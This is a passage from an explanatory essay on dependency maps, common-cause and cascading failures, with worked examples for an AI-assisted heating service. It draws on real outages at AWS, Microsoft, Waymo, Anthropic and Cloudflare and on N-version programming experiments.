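The gateways and the caretakers also share a mobile network, because the landlord bought all the SIM cards in one contract. Suppose a power cut a few streets away shuts down both the local broadband equipment and the nearest mobile mast. The office can no longer monitor the flats or phone the caretakers. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, point out that electricity and information technology often act as hubs through which trouble spreads to other infrastructure.

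Somebody with very little technical skill could find these two problems by asking which login the override page uses and who supplies the SIM cards. The landlord could then give the page its own login and move the caretakers' phones to another operator, after checking that the new operator doesn't use the same masts.

### The common-cause calculation

When several parts fail for the same reason, engineers call it a common-cause failure. Even a small proportion of such failures can make backups much less useful.

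Suppose two backups each fail, when needed, with probability 0.001. If the failures are independent, the probability that both fail is 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001, or one in a million. Now suppose that 5% of each backup's failures come from a cause that always disables both. If *q* is the probability that one backup fails and *β* is the proportion of its failures with the shared cause, the probability that both fail is approximately:

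*βq* + ((1 − *β*)*q*)² = 0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.00005

This probability is about one in 20,000, about 50 times what it would be if the failures were independent. Nearly all of it comes from the shared cause, so adding a third backup exposed to the same cause would reduce it by less than 2%. Halving the proportion of shared failures would reduce it by almost half.

The 5% is invented, and the landlord would struggle to measure the real figure. At one double failure in every 20,000 occasions, the service's records may never contain an example. But the assessor may not need a precise figure, because with these backups, shared causes produce more double failures than coincidence does once they account for more than about one failure in a thousand. If the map shows a shared login service, removing that dependency probably helps more than buying another backup. The same caution applies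 to two AI models that check each other's work, since they may make the same mistakes.

The formula leaves out one unpleasant possibility, which is that the backups interfere with each other.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

The cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS) had a long outage in its Northern Virginia region on 19 and 20 October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the outage to a failure in name lookup for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services rely on.

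A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan, which lists the addresses where DynamoDB can be reached. Another program, the Enactor, publishes the plan. AWS ran three copies of the Enactor in separate groups of data centres, so that updates could continue if one failed. They collided as follows:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, then started to publish it. Unusual delays held it up.
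2. Meanwhile, the Planner wrote many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly published one of them.
3. The delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional address and replaced the new plan with its old one. It had checked the plan's age only at the start, and the result of that check was now out of date.
4. The second Enactor was clearing away very old plans. It deleted the one that had just gone live.
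5. DynamoDB's main regional address now had an empty record, and the deletion left the system in a state in which no Enactor could publish another plan. Engineers had to repair it by hand.

AWS describes this as a latent defect, a fault that does nothing until particular conditions occur together. The collision needed two Enactors, so the spare copies added a new way to fail, as the second temperature sensor did in the heating service. An assessor who multiplied three small failure probabilities would have missed the danger. A map that showed timing would at least have given someone a reason to ask how long the age check's result stayed valid.

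DynamoDB failed at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time and recovered in just under three hours, but the wider disruption lasted until 2:20 the next afternoon. The system that manages AWS's rented servers used DynamoDB to keep track of the physical machines. Servers already running kept working, but customers could not start new ones. When DynamoDB recovered, the management system became overloaded trying to re-establish contact with many machines at once, and AWS had no set procedure for recovering from that. Later, new servers started before their network settings had arrived. Automatic health checks then wrongly reported working equipment as faulty and took some of it out of service.

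Several of the failures affected the means of repair:

- Some customers got errors when they tried to sign in to manage their services, including services in other regions.
- Customers could not open support cases for nearly three hours. The support system had moved to another region as planned, but a program that supplied account details was giving invalid answers, which locked out legitimate users. AWS had designed the support system to bypass that program if it failed to answer successfully, but had not allowed for wrong answers.
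- Engineers had to restore some of AWS's own internal tools before the recovery could progress.
- Companies that used Amazon Connect, a call-centre service, had callers who heard busy tones or error messages. A landlord with a helpline on Connect and a forecasting model in the same region could have lost both.

Being in a region far from Virginia did not always protect customers. A defect in Redshift, a data-analysis service, made it call a login function in Virginia, so for about an hour and a half customers in every region could not run queries with one common type of login. AWS also switched off the Planner and Enactor worldwide until it could fix them, presumably because other regions ran the same software.

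This is the company's own account and is unusually detailed about the mechanism. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter about the software industry, complains that it doesn't properly explain why recovery took so long. The newsletter also repeats a claim by *The Register*, a technology news site, that AWS had lost experienced staff who knew the systems well. That claim is hard to check from outside, but it's a good reason to list people by name on a dependency map.

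In people's homes, the effects depended on how much a device could do without the cloud. OPB's *Amazon cloud computing outage disrupts Snapchat, Ring and many other online services* (2025) lists Amazon's Ring doorbells and Alexa speakers among the products affected. Eight Sleep's heated, adjustable beds had some of the worst problems. According to 404 Media's *The AWS Outage Bricked People’s $2,700 Smartbeds*, some had their heat turned all the way up and others got stuck in a sitting position. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1243* adds that the beds reportedly relied on a cloud-hosted deep-learning model to regulate temperature, and kept their previous settings when they lost contact with it.

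The beds had buttons for changing the temperature, but Tom's Guide's *5 surprising victims of the AWS outage* explains that these needed an internet connection too, so they were not an independent backup. Two days after the outage, the company introduced a backup mode that used Bluetooth. Tom's Guide also reported that the Litter-Robot 4, a self-cleaning cat litter box, did not clean itself, although its maker had said that all its functions would work, with possible delays in the app. A buyer could have tested this by unplugging the router and watching whether the box still cleaned itself.

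Earlier failures had already revealed these dependencies. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* describes how a DynamoDB failure in the same region in September 2015 affected other AWS services. BNN Bloomberg (2021) reported that during another AWS outage, in December 2021, smart light bulbs stopped responding to voice commands and some Ring users could not get into their homes without the phone app. An assessor can learn a lot about a supplier's dependencies from its old outage reports.

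Google Home, which controls lights, speakers and other household devices, had an outage that began late on 17 August 2026. Android Authority's *Google Home devices should now be up and running again* (2026) reports that devices silently failed to respond to voice commands. Android Central's *Google Home outage left Nest devices stuck and unresponsive* also describes frozen screens and broken routines, which are sequences of actions that users set up in advance. Restarting or resetting the devices didn't seem to help. Android Authority noted that Google had no status page for Home devices. Owners therefore had no official place to check whether the fault was in their own equipment.

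Android Authority's *Google Home users lose hands-free control of Nest Thermostats* (2026) reported that a smaller fault a month earlier stopped people from adjusting their thermostats by voice, though they could still use the app. The map of the heating service therefore needs separate arrows for the assistant, the app and the override page.

### Does connecting systems make them more fragile?

These outages make connections look dangerous, and a well-known mathematical model supports that impression. In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009) modelled two networks that depend on each other, such as power stations and the computers that control them. Each power station is paired with one computer, and if either stops working, so does the other. A station or computer also stops if it loses its connection to the main group of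 working nodes in its own network.

Suppose some power stations fail at random. The computers that depend on them stop. Any stations now cut off from the main group also stop, which disables more computers. Losing those computers breaks up the computer network, which stops more power stations. Failures pass back and forth between the two networks until nothing more fails or almost nothing is left running.

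If the links within each network are random and each node has *k* on average, a single network keeps a large working group as long as more than 1/*k* of its nodes survive the initial failure. The coupled pair needs more than 2.4554/*k*. With four links per node, a single network can lose up to 75% of its nodes, while the coupled pair collapses after losing about 39%.

The collapse is also sudden. In the single network, the working group shrinks gradually to nothing, but in the coupled pair, about 31% of nodes still work just before the threshold and virtually none just after it. An operator watching the number of working nodes would therefore get little warning. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review, describes the same contrast between gradual and abrupt failure.

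Buldyrev and colleagues also found that highly connected nodes, which make a single network more resistant to random failures, can become a weakness when two networks depend on each other. This is because a hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other. In the heating service, the message service is a hub and might depend on a certificate that one employee has to remember to renew.

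Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2017), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence*, objected that real power grids don't behave like this. When a power line fails, its current moves to other lines, possibly hundreds of miles away, and can overload them. Losing a control computer doesn't immediately switch off the equipment it monitors. A working communication network can also help stop a blackout from spreading, because operators can use it to see overloaded lines and reduce demand.

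Researchers simulated the 2,383-node Polish power grid and coupled it to a communication network with a similar layout. In one set of experiments, they disabled 5% of the nodes at random and let the failures develop for up to 30 simulated minutes. Every minute, a control centre collected the measurements it could still receive and calculated the smallest cuts in supply and demand that would relieve the overloads. They ran 1,000 random disturbances for each setting. One measure of robustness was the probability that the grid still met at least half of the original demand. The effect of adding connections depended on how failures could cross between the networks.

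| Version of the model | How failures cross between the networks | Effect of more connections |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Communications keep working whatever happens to the power | More robust |
| Intermediate | If an area loses half its power demand, its communication node has a 50% chance of failing, and so on in proportion | More robust, though less than in the ideal version |
| Vulnerable | A failure on either side immediately stops the connected node on the other | Less robust |

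When Korkali and colleagues ran Buldyrev's model on the same networks, more connections always made things worse. They consider their own vulnerable version unrealistic for power grids, where control equipment nearly always has backup batteries. They also acknowledge that their results come from simulations and that any particular grid would behave differently.

A moderate number of connections between networks may be safest. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011) found that adding some connections reduced the chance of a large cascade in one network by 70%, because its neighbour could absorb extra load. With too many connections, the neighbour passed on too much of its own load. But in simulations by Korkali and colleagues, the best result came from either no coupling or full coupling.

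Which model suits a given system depends mainly on what happens when a connection breaks. If the part at the other end stops or gets stuck in a dangerous position, Buldyrev's model is the better guide. If that part can carry on safely alone, and a working connection helps people contain other failures, Korkali's intermediate version is closer. The Eight Sleep beds fell into the first case, at least until the company added Bluetooth control. AWS's rented servers fell partly into each, because servers already running survived the loss of the system that managed them, but nobody could launch new ones.

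The landlord can apply this test to the link between the cloud and each flat. If the valve stays where the last command left it, a lost connection on a freezing night could leave the flat dangerously cold. If an ordinary thermostat in the gateway takes over and holds 18°C, the flat stays warm. The connection then makes the tenant safer overall, because staff can use it to spot broken valves. A device's fallback state is what it does by itself when it loses its connection or cannot decide. The map should show the fallback state beside each arrow, with the date somebody last saw it work.

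Neither model covers a connection that works as intended but delivers a harmful command. A gateway that keeps working when no messages arrive might still act on a faulty forecast and shut all 2,000 valves. The assessor therefore has to ask what happens at each arrow if nothing arrives and if something wrong arrives, as AWS discovered with its support system.

### Signs that a map is wrong or out of date

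A map can be wrong from the start, or become wrong when a supplier changes its service without telling the landlord. The clearest evidence of a mistake is an incident that spreads between two parts with no arrow between them. For example, a customer who used Redshift in Europe probably would not have drawn an arrow to Virginia before October 2025.

Other signs are visible without an incident:

- The backups share nothing at all. They nearly always have something in common, even if it's only electricity or the person on call, so the assessor probably stopped following the arrows too soon.
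- The landlord pays a supplier that isn't on the map, or the gateways' traffic records show an address that nobody recognises.
- The map is older than the last change of model, contract or device software.
- Nobody can say when a fallback last worked, or the only evidence is the manufacturer's description.
- The recovery plan relies on a supplier's support page and has no telephone number.

The assessor can also check the map by asking a caretaker to describe the last serious heating failure, step by step, and following the account on the map. If the repair involved a spare key in somebody's desk or a call to a retired engineer, those belong on the map too.

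## How a small failure spreads through servers and fleets

A dependency map shows which parts a fault could reach, but not how fast it would spread or where it would stop. Large outages often start with a small fault and grow because of how the healthy parts respond. When a server fails, for example, other servers take over its work, and the extra work may make them fail too. A failure that spreads this way is called a cascading failure. Fleets of vehicles can have a similar problem if the vehicles all need help from the same few people at once.

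### Load passed to the surviving servers

On 12 November 2026, most users of Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations, lost access to their mailboxes for almost 24 hours. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports problems in more than 70 countries, including cancelled operations and disrupted cancer referrals in Britain. The outage did not involve connected devices, and Microsoft said the cause was "not related to cyber or AI". But the landlord's message service probably also spreads its work over many servers, so it could fail in the same way.

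The trouble began in a networking gateway, a large group of servers that connects users to Exchange Online and other services. Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive, described three conditions that combined, and ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) quotes his account at length:

- In July, Microsoft began sending the gateway servers a fix that contained a latent defect. Under some workloads, tasks inside a server queued for the same resource until the server stopped responding. The fix ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble, and load tests on less powerful machines had missed the defect.
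- About 15 hours before the outage, Teams, Microsoft's chat and meetings service, switched to this gateway from a separate one. Microsoft keeps two gateways so that services can do this, and considers such switches routine.
- Nearly 14% of the gateway's server capacity was out of service after an unrelated problem the day before. The gateway had capacity to spare, so this did no harm on its own.

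Servers began to fail when US traffic reached its daily peak. Microsoft's traffic management redirected users from the failed servers to working ones, pushing those towards failure too. In less than two hours, more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding. El Cronista's (2026) summary of Microsoft's final report applies that percentage only to North America, whereas Lamanna applied it to the whole fleet.

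Three harmless conditions can together cause a collapse, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a gateway has 100 servers that share traffic equally, each server can carry one unit of traffic, and the defect affects any server loaded above 85% of capacity.

| Situation | Traffic | Working servers | Load on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 60 units | 100 | 60% |
| Teams switches over | 72 units | 100 | 72% |
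| 14 servers are out | 60 units | 86 | 70% |
| Both at once | 72 units | 86 | 84% |
| Both, and two more servers fail | 72 units | 84 | 86% |

In the last row, the defect affects every remaining server. With servers at 84%, the operators could safely lose only one more, though they might have thought they had a decent margin because 16% of each server's capacity appeared to be spare. Turning away one unit of traffic would have kept the other 84 servers just under the limit, but nobody would have had a reason to do that unless they knew about the defect.

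The example also suggests why Microsoft misdiagnosed the outage at first. According to Outlook India's *Microsoft Fixes Global Outage After Over 24 Hours*, the company blamed "elevated load" in its early updates. About three hours in, it worked out that traffic had not risen and that too few servers were sharing it. In the example, the load on each server rises from 84% to 86% while the total stays at 72 units. Someone looking only at individual servers could easily mistake lost capacity for extra traffic.

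Microsoft had divided the gateway into regions and thousands of smaller units, and the barriers between them should have contained the failure. iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* reports that the barriers did not work "due to a separate issue", which Lamanna did not describe. Without that description, customers who rely on similar barriers at another provider cannot tell whether those barriers have the same weakness.

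Windows Central's *Microsoft reveals how a hidden software defect spiraled* (2026) reports that, in response to the incident, Microsoft plans to change how it distributes traffic, partition the gateway's capacity, change how Teams traffic responds to a failure, and make its failure zones smaller. A failure zone is a group of servers or devices separated from the rest so that a failure inside it stays there.

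A smaller zone has less spare capacity of its own, so losing a few servers can overload it. Suppose the invented gateway consists of ten separate groups of ten servers, and each group handles 7.2 units of traffic. The 14 missing servers leave six groups with nine servers and four groups with eight. A group of nine runs at 80%, but a group of eight runs at 90%, so the defect stops four groups and cuts off 40% of users. The undivided gateway would have survived the same conditions. But each further server failure can now stop at most one more group, whereas two further failures would have brought down the whole undivided gateway. To limit how far failures spread without causing these smaller outages, Microsoft would have to keep more spare servers in each zone.

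Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, had already failed in a similar way in October 2025. ITPro's *The Microsoft Azure outage explained* says that a faulty configuration change stopped many servers in the network that delivers customers' web content from loading properly. As those servers dropped out, traffic became unbalanced across the rest, and service got worse even in regions that the original fault had not affected. A software bug had also defeated the protection against faulty changes. Two outages are too few to estimate how often such protections fail, but they are a good reason to ask a supplier when it last tested its own protections.

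### A queue for human help

A fleet of driverless cars can have the same kind of problem with its remote workers instead of its servers. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, designs its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer.

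Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced these confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment and that they had worked during smaller outages. On the day of the blackout, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. But from about 5 p.m. confirmation requests rose far above normal, and some cars stood at junctions waiting for replies. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

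In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) stated that 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest people had to retrieve it. Waymo noted that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. A summary of a later hearing by the county's transportation authority, SFCTA (2026), mentions over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which is more cars than Waymo had in the area. That figure is probably the number of stops.

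The example below uses invented rates to show how a precaution that worked in small outages could go so wrong in a big one, because the rates needed to reconstruct that evening are not public. Waymo (2026) reports that about 70 remote agents were on duty worldwide in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. However, *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (Axios, 2026) reports that none of the seven companies that answered a senator's questions disclosed how often remote staff step in.

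Suppose 800 cars share 20 agents, and each request takes an agent one minute, so the agents can answer 20 requests a minute. On a normal day, each moving car asks for help once every 80 minutes. That makes 10 requests a minute, so the agents are busy half the time. In a blackout, each moving car asks once every 20 minutes. At first, that makes 40 requests a minute, twice as many as the agents can answer, so the number of stopped cars grows by 20 a minute.

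The queue doesn't grow for ever, because a stopped car sends no new requests. If *S* cars have stopped, the other 800 − *S* send (800 − *S*)/20 requests a minute. The queue levels off when this equals the 20 requests a minute that the agents can answer:

(800 − *S*)/20 = 20, so *S* = 400

After ten minutes, about 160 cars have stopped, and after twenty, about 250. Eventually half the fleet is stopped at any moment, and a car that requests help stays stopped for about 20 minutes. The next table shows how the result depends on the assumptions.

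| Change to the blackout example | Cars stopped once the queue settles |
|---|---|
| No change | 400 |
| Five more agents | 300 |
| Jammed streets make each request take 90 seconds | About 530 |
| Cars ask a quarter as often | About 10, with no queue |

Cutting unnecessary requests solves the problem, while hiring a quarter more staff still leaves 300 cars in the road. Waymo chose mainly to cut requests. It can now mark a region as blacked out, and *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) quotes a Waymo director as saying that cars in a regionwide outage need not contact remote staff at dark traffic lights. This removes a delay, but also a second opinion. Whether it is safe depends partly on how often remote staff used to tell a car not to go, a figure missing from Waymo's answer to the commission about the blackout.

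The order in which agents take requests also matters. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith speculates that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could have made delays spiral beyond what a staff shortage would cause. He notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, which would require agents to free particular cars first. SFCTA reports that Waymo has since created a kind of triage system to prioritize problems.

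The city's emergency dispatchers also had to queue. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) records 31 calls from dispatchers to Waymo's hotline for first responders, totaling over two and a half hours, mostly on hold. One person was on the line for 53 minutes. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. The event that stopped the cars also produced more calls than the hotline meant for such situations could handle.

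Six months earlier, on 8 June 2025, dispatchers had called the same hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text. Anyone assessing Waymo's emergency plans that summer could have learned more from the record of those calls than from a written promise that hotline calls would be answered.

The backlog of requests does not explain everything that went wrong in the blackout. Firefighters sent to the burning substation at 2:18 p.m. found a Waymo blocking the way, well before the surge that Waymo describes. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* also reports that 5G mobile service failed and that cars lost contact with their base. Waymo's answer to the commission does not mention lost connections. If lost connections were an important cause, extra agents would have done little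 to help cars that could not reach them.

Waymo told the commission that, besides changing the cars' software, it had added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. This should let staff respond before a long queue forms. At the hearing in March 2026, the company admitted it had performed badly. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* quotes its promise to keep a line of communication open during large events. But according to SFCTA, the company would not say how many cars it has for each remote operator, how long disabled cars had blocked traffic, or when it would increase its capacity to respond. Without those figures, outsiders cannot repeat the queue calculation with real numbers.

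### A fallback that is safe for only one car

The blackout also exposed a problem with the cars' fallback state. Autonomous vehicles are generally programmed to stop and ask for help when they are unsure what to do, according to Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University (Fortune, 2025). He thought the trouble in San Francisco looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars.

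Stopping is often a sensible choice for one car, since other traffic can usually get round it. But if a hundred cars in the same district stop for the same reason, they can block one another, as well as buses, fire engines and recovery crews. Each car may have behaved as its designers intended, so a test of a single car could miss the danger.

SFMTA found 42 reported incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of the reports mentioned more than one vehicle. In seven incidents, a stationary Waymo blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was 41 minutes late. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended service to new passengers, which did not by itself move the cars already in the road.

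These numbers are rough. SFMTA acknowledges that the city does not design its records to measure the effects of driverless cars, and that the power cut would have caused congestion anyway. It also thinks that busy staff left many incidents unrecorded. Waymo knew of two occasions when first responders had moved its cars, but the city had documented at least four.

An industry standard, SAE J3016, uses the term "minimal risk condition" for the state that an automated vehicle should reach when it cannot continue its trip. As a remedy, Smith wants the standard to set a minimum for how safe that state must be. He says a system arguably deserves a lower automation rating if it simply pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not.

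This would help, but a rule about individual cars cannot solve the whole problem. A car can pull over only if there is a free space, and in a large outage hundreds of cars may need one. The city addresses this more directly by asking regulators to require emergency plans that grow with the size of the fleet. It also wants companies to test those plans with local agencies.

Waymo was involved in another traffic jam in San Francisco during the Fourth of July celebrations in 2026. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that the mayor responded by asking for statewide standards for driverless cars during major events and emergencies. A holiday crowd is a different problem from a dark traffic light, so the jam doesn't mean that the blackout remedies failed. It does suggest that those remedies left the cars vulnerable to other situations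 that affect many of them at once.

The landlord could make a similar mistake with the heating valves. Suppose each valve opens fully when it loses its connection, because overheating a flat for a few hours is usually less dangerous than leaving a frail tenant without heat. This works in one flat, but a building has 200 flats with one radiator each, and its boiler can supply only 120 radiators at full flow. If the message service fails and all 200 valves open, the boiler can provide at most 60% of the heat required. Radiators near the pump may get more than their share, leaving flats at the far end cold. An assessor can find this problem by asking, for every fallback, what would happen if all the devices used it at once.

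### Why a system stays down after the trigger has gone

An outage can continue after its original cause is gone. In what engineers call a metastable failure, a brief disturbance can start a loop that keeps the system overloaded until someone breaks the loop.

This seems to have happened in the Microsoft outage. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* reports that waiting traffic overloaded the servers as they came back and made them unresponsive again. Outlook India adds that mail servers outside Microsoft kept resending undelivered messages, so each restored server received a backlog as soon as it came online.

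The invented gateway shows why restarting a few servers at a time would not have worked. Suppose 20 servers are still running after the collapse, and Teams then moves back to its own gateway. Traffic falls to the normal 60 units, which 100 servers could carry at 60% of capacity. But the 20 remaining servers would have to carry three units each, three times their capacity. A restarted server would take its share of the traffic and fail. The same gateway could therefore handle the same traffic comfortably or hardly at all, depending on how many servers are already working.

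To recover, engineers can either prepare at least 71 servers before letting all the traffic return, so that each runs below 85%, or limit the traffic to what the working servers can carry, which is 17 units for 20 servers, and admit more as others restart. Microsoft did something like both. According to iTnews, its engineers updated large blocks of servers at once, sometimes more than half a region, and IBTimes UK reports that they restored traffic gradually.

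Retries make recovery harder. If every sender tries three times, 60 units of traffic can become 180, enough to overload all 100 servers. Microsoft also had to avoid losing email, so it extended the retry period from 24 to 48 hours. This protected the messages but presumably kept more of them in the queue.

The defect's age slowed the repair too. Microsoft's usual tools for undoing a change could not quickly reverse one made months earlier, so engineers wrote an update that restored the earlier code. El Cronista lists five steps for each server: take it out of service, restart it, apply the update, restart it again and return it to the pool.

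The overload that prolonged Amazon's outage in October 2025, after its database had recovered, was similar. Waymo's traffic jam is a less clear example. Stopped cars may have kept the streets jammed and delayed other cars, but many traffic lights were still dark that evening, so we cannot tell whether the jam sustained itself or was sustained by the continuing power cut.

A two-second network failure could start such a loop in the heating service. Suppose it disconnects the gateways in all 2,000 flats. When the network returns, every gateway immediately sends a request to the login service, which can answer 50 requests a second, in order of arrival. If a gateway gets no answer within 10 seconds, it sends a new request and discards any answer to the old one.

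1. In the first 10 seconds, the service logs in 500 gateways.
2. The other 1,500 gateways give up and send new requests, which join the queue behind the old ones.
3. The service spends the next 30 seconds answering the 1,500 old requests, and the gateways ignore the answers.
4. By the time the service reaches the newer requests, the gateways have given up on those as well.

After that, 1,500 requests arrive every 10 seconds and the service answers only 500, so it never catches up. Even at twice the speed, it would answer only 1,000 and still fall behind. Someone monitoring the login service might think it is busy but healthy, because it answers 50 requests a second without errors, even though a two-second fault has left 1,500 flats disconnected.

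Staff could break the loop by emptying the queue and reconnecting the gateways in small batches. The landlord could prevent it by having each gateway wait a random time of up to five minutes before its first attempt. About seven requests would arrive each second, which the service could easily handle. A trial in 20 flats would probably not reveal the need for this delay, because the service would log in all 20 gateways in less than half a second.

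## What AI components add

Most of the failures so far could have happened without AI. Ordinary servers can overload one another, and Waymo's cars blocked the streets while they waited for people. AI components can fail in the same ways, but they also make some dangers worse. For example, a model can return a wrong answer that looks normal, a second model can approve it, and an agent can turn it into a command for a valve.

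### Wrong answers with no error message

When ordinary software fails, it often produces an error. If the heating service's database stops, the forecasting model receives an error instead of a reading, which can trigger an alarm. A faulty model, however, usually still returns an answer in the right format. A target of 14°C is valid, for example, and neither the gateway nor the valve can check whether it is right for that flat.

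Anthropic, the company behind the Claude language models, had this problem in August and September 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that overlapped:

- From 5 August, the company's systems sent some requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers meant for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in load balancing sent many more the wrong way, and in the worst hour the figure reached 16%.
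- On 25 August, a faulty setting made some models occasionally produce characters that made no sense, such as Thai in an answer to an English question.
- In late August, engineers rewrote the code that selects each next word. They removed an old workaround because they thought they had fixed the problem behind it. But the workaround had also been hiding a latent defect in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chips. The defect came and went with unrelated details, such as whether debugging tools were on.

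Users began complaining in early August, but the company could not at first tell their complaints apart from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation late in the month and fixed most of the faults in the first half of September. Its own tests had missed the deterioration, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Symptoms also differed between types of hardware, so the complaints did not point to one cause.

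A test can easily miss a fault of this size. Suppose the landlord checks the heating assistant every night with 500 fresh sample requests, and it normally gets 95% right. A fault then sends 0.8% of requests to a server where the assistant gets only half right. The average score falls by 0.8% of 45 points, or 0.36 points, but chance alone typically moves the nightly score by about one point. The landlord would need roughly 15,000 requests a night for the drop to be twice the chance variation. If the fault spread to 16% of requests, the score would fall by about seven points and the 500-request check would probably catch it.

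An average error rate also doesn't show who is affected. Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again. If 0.8% of the forecasting model's targets were wrong and the errors were spread evenly, each flat would get a bad target less than once a day, for 15 minutes, and nobody would notice. If the same 16 flats received all the bad targets, the error rate would be the same, but those flats could be dangerously cold by morning.

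Systems without AI can also fail silently, as the dead sensor that kept supplying 21°C showed. Anthropic's faults were also in the infrastructure around its models, not in anything the models had learned. But a language model's answers vary so much in normal use that a small deterioration is harder to see than in a program that always gives the same answer. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and planned to run them continuously on its live systems. It still asks users to report problems. The landlord has one advantage, because a thermometer can show that a flat is cold whatever the model's output looks like.

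### Data that stops a network

A model can also cause an outage without making a mistake. Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites, uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. The model reads a "feature file", a list of the traits it uses to make the prediction. Cloudflare (2025) explains how this file brought down much of its network on 18 November 2025:

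1. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on a database. A query that built the feature file then began to return duplicate rows.
2. The file normally had about 60 features, and the software that read it had a limit of 200. The new file exceeded the limit.
3. Cloudflare's systems sent the file to every machine in the network, as they did every few minutes.
4. The software that handled traffic could not cope with the oversized file and returned errors to visitors.

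Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, about three hours after the first errors. The fault was confusing at first because the network kept recovering and failing again. Engineers had updated only part of the database, so every five minutes the system could produce either a good file or a bad one. Cloudflare's status page, which ran on another company's equipment, also went down by coincidence, and staff suspected an attack. Most customers could not log in to manage their services because the login page relied on another Cloudflare product that had failed.

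Cloudflare was also moving customers from an old version of its traffic software to a new one. When the two versions failed, the new one returned errors, while the old one kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers who blocked suspected bots therefore turned away large numbers of real visitors. Cloudflare considered the old version's failure less harmful and used that version to restore some services. In a system that controls physical equipment, a failure like the old version's could be worse than an error, because a gateway that receives a wrong target does not enter its fallback state.

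Any configuration file can cause an outage like this, and the Azure failure of October 2025 also began with a faulty change. The AI component mattered because it needed fresh data across the network. Bots change their tactics quickly, so Cloudflare regards distributing the file often and rapidly as critical, which leaves little time to try each new file on a few machines first. The planned fixes need no expertise in AI. Cloudflare plans to check files from its own systems as strictly as files from users, and to add more switches that turn a feature off across the whole network. An assessor of the heating service could ask what happens if the forecasting model's data file arrives empty, doubled in length or a day old.

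### Two models, one mistake

Having a second model check the first helps catch silent errors only if the two models make different mistakes.

Engineers once had similar hopes for ordinary software. In "N-version programming", separate teams write programs from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. Nancy Leveson, who later developed STPA, tested this idea with the computer scientist John Knight. Their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, describes 27 programs written by students at two universities. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. After passing 200 acceptance tests, each ran on a million more.

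The 27 programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. If their failures had been independent, at least two programs would have failed together on about 127 of the million tests, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). This happened on 1,255 tests, and on two of them eight programs failed at once.

Programs from one university shared faults with programs from the other, so bad habits picked up by classmates don't explain the overlap. In one shared fault, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's limited precision. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. They also warn that their result comes from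 one small application and does not mean that N-version programming never works. Some of its supporters attacked the experiment anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They used 23 models, five agent systems and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the acceptance tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Most of the shared failures came from a single geometrical error. To check whether three points fit inside a circle, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is not always the smallest circle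 that contains them.

Voting still helped. When Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs, the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. But one very bad program accounted for more than half of the single-program failures. Without it, the average would have been about 173, so much of the improvement came from outvoting that one program. The groups that still failed did so on about 416 tests on average and never on more than 419, so voting probably removed the mistakes that only one program made and left the one that several shared.

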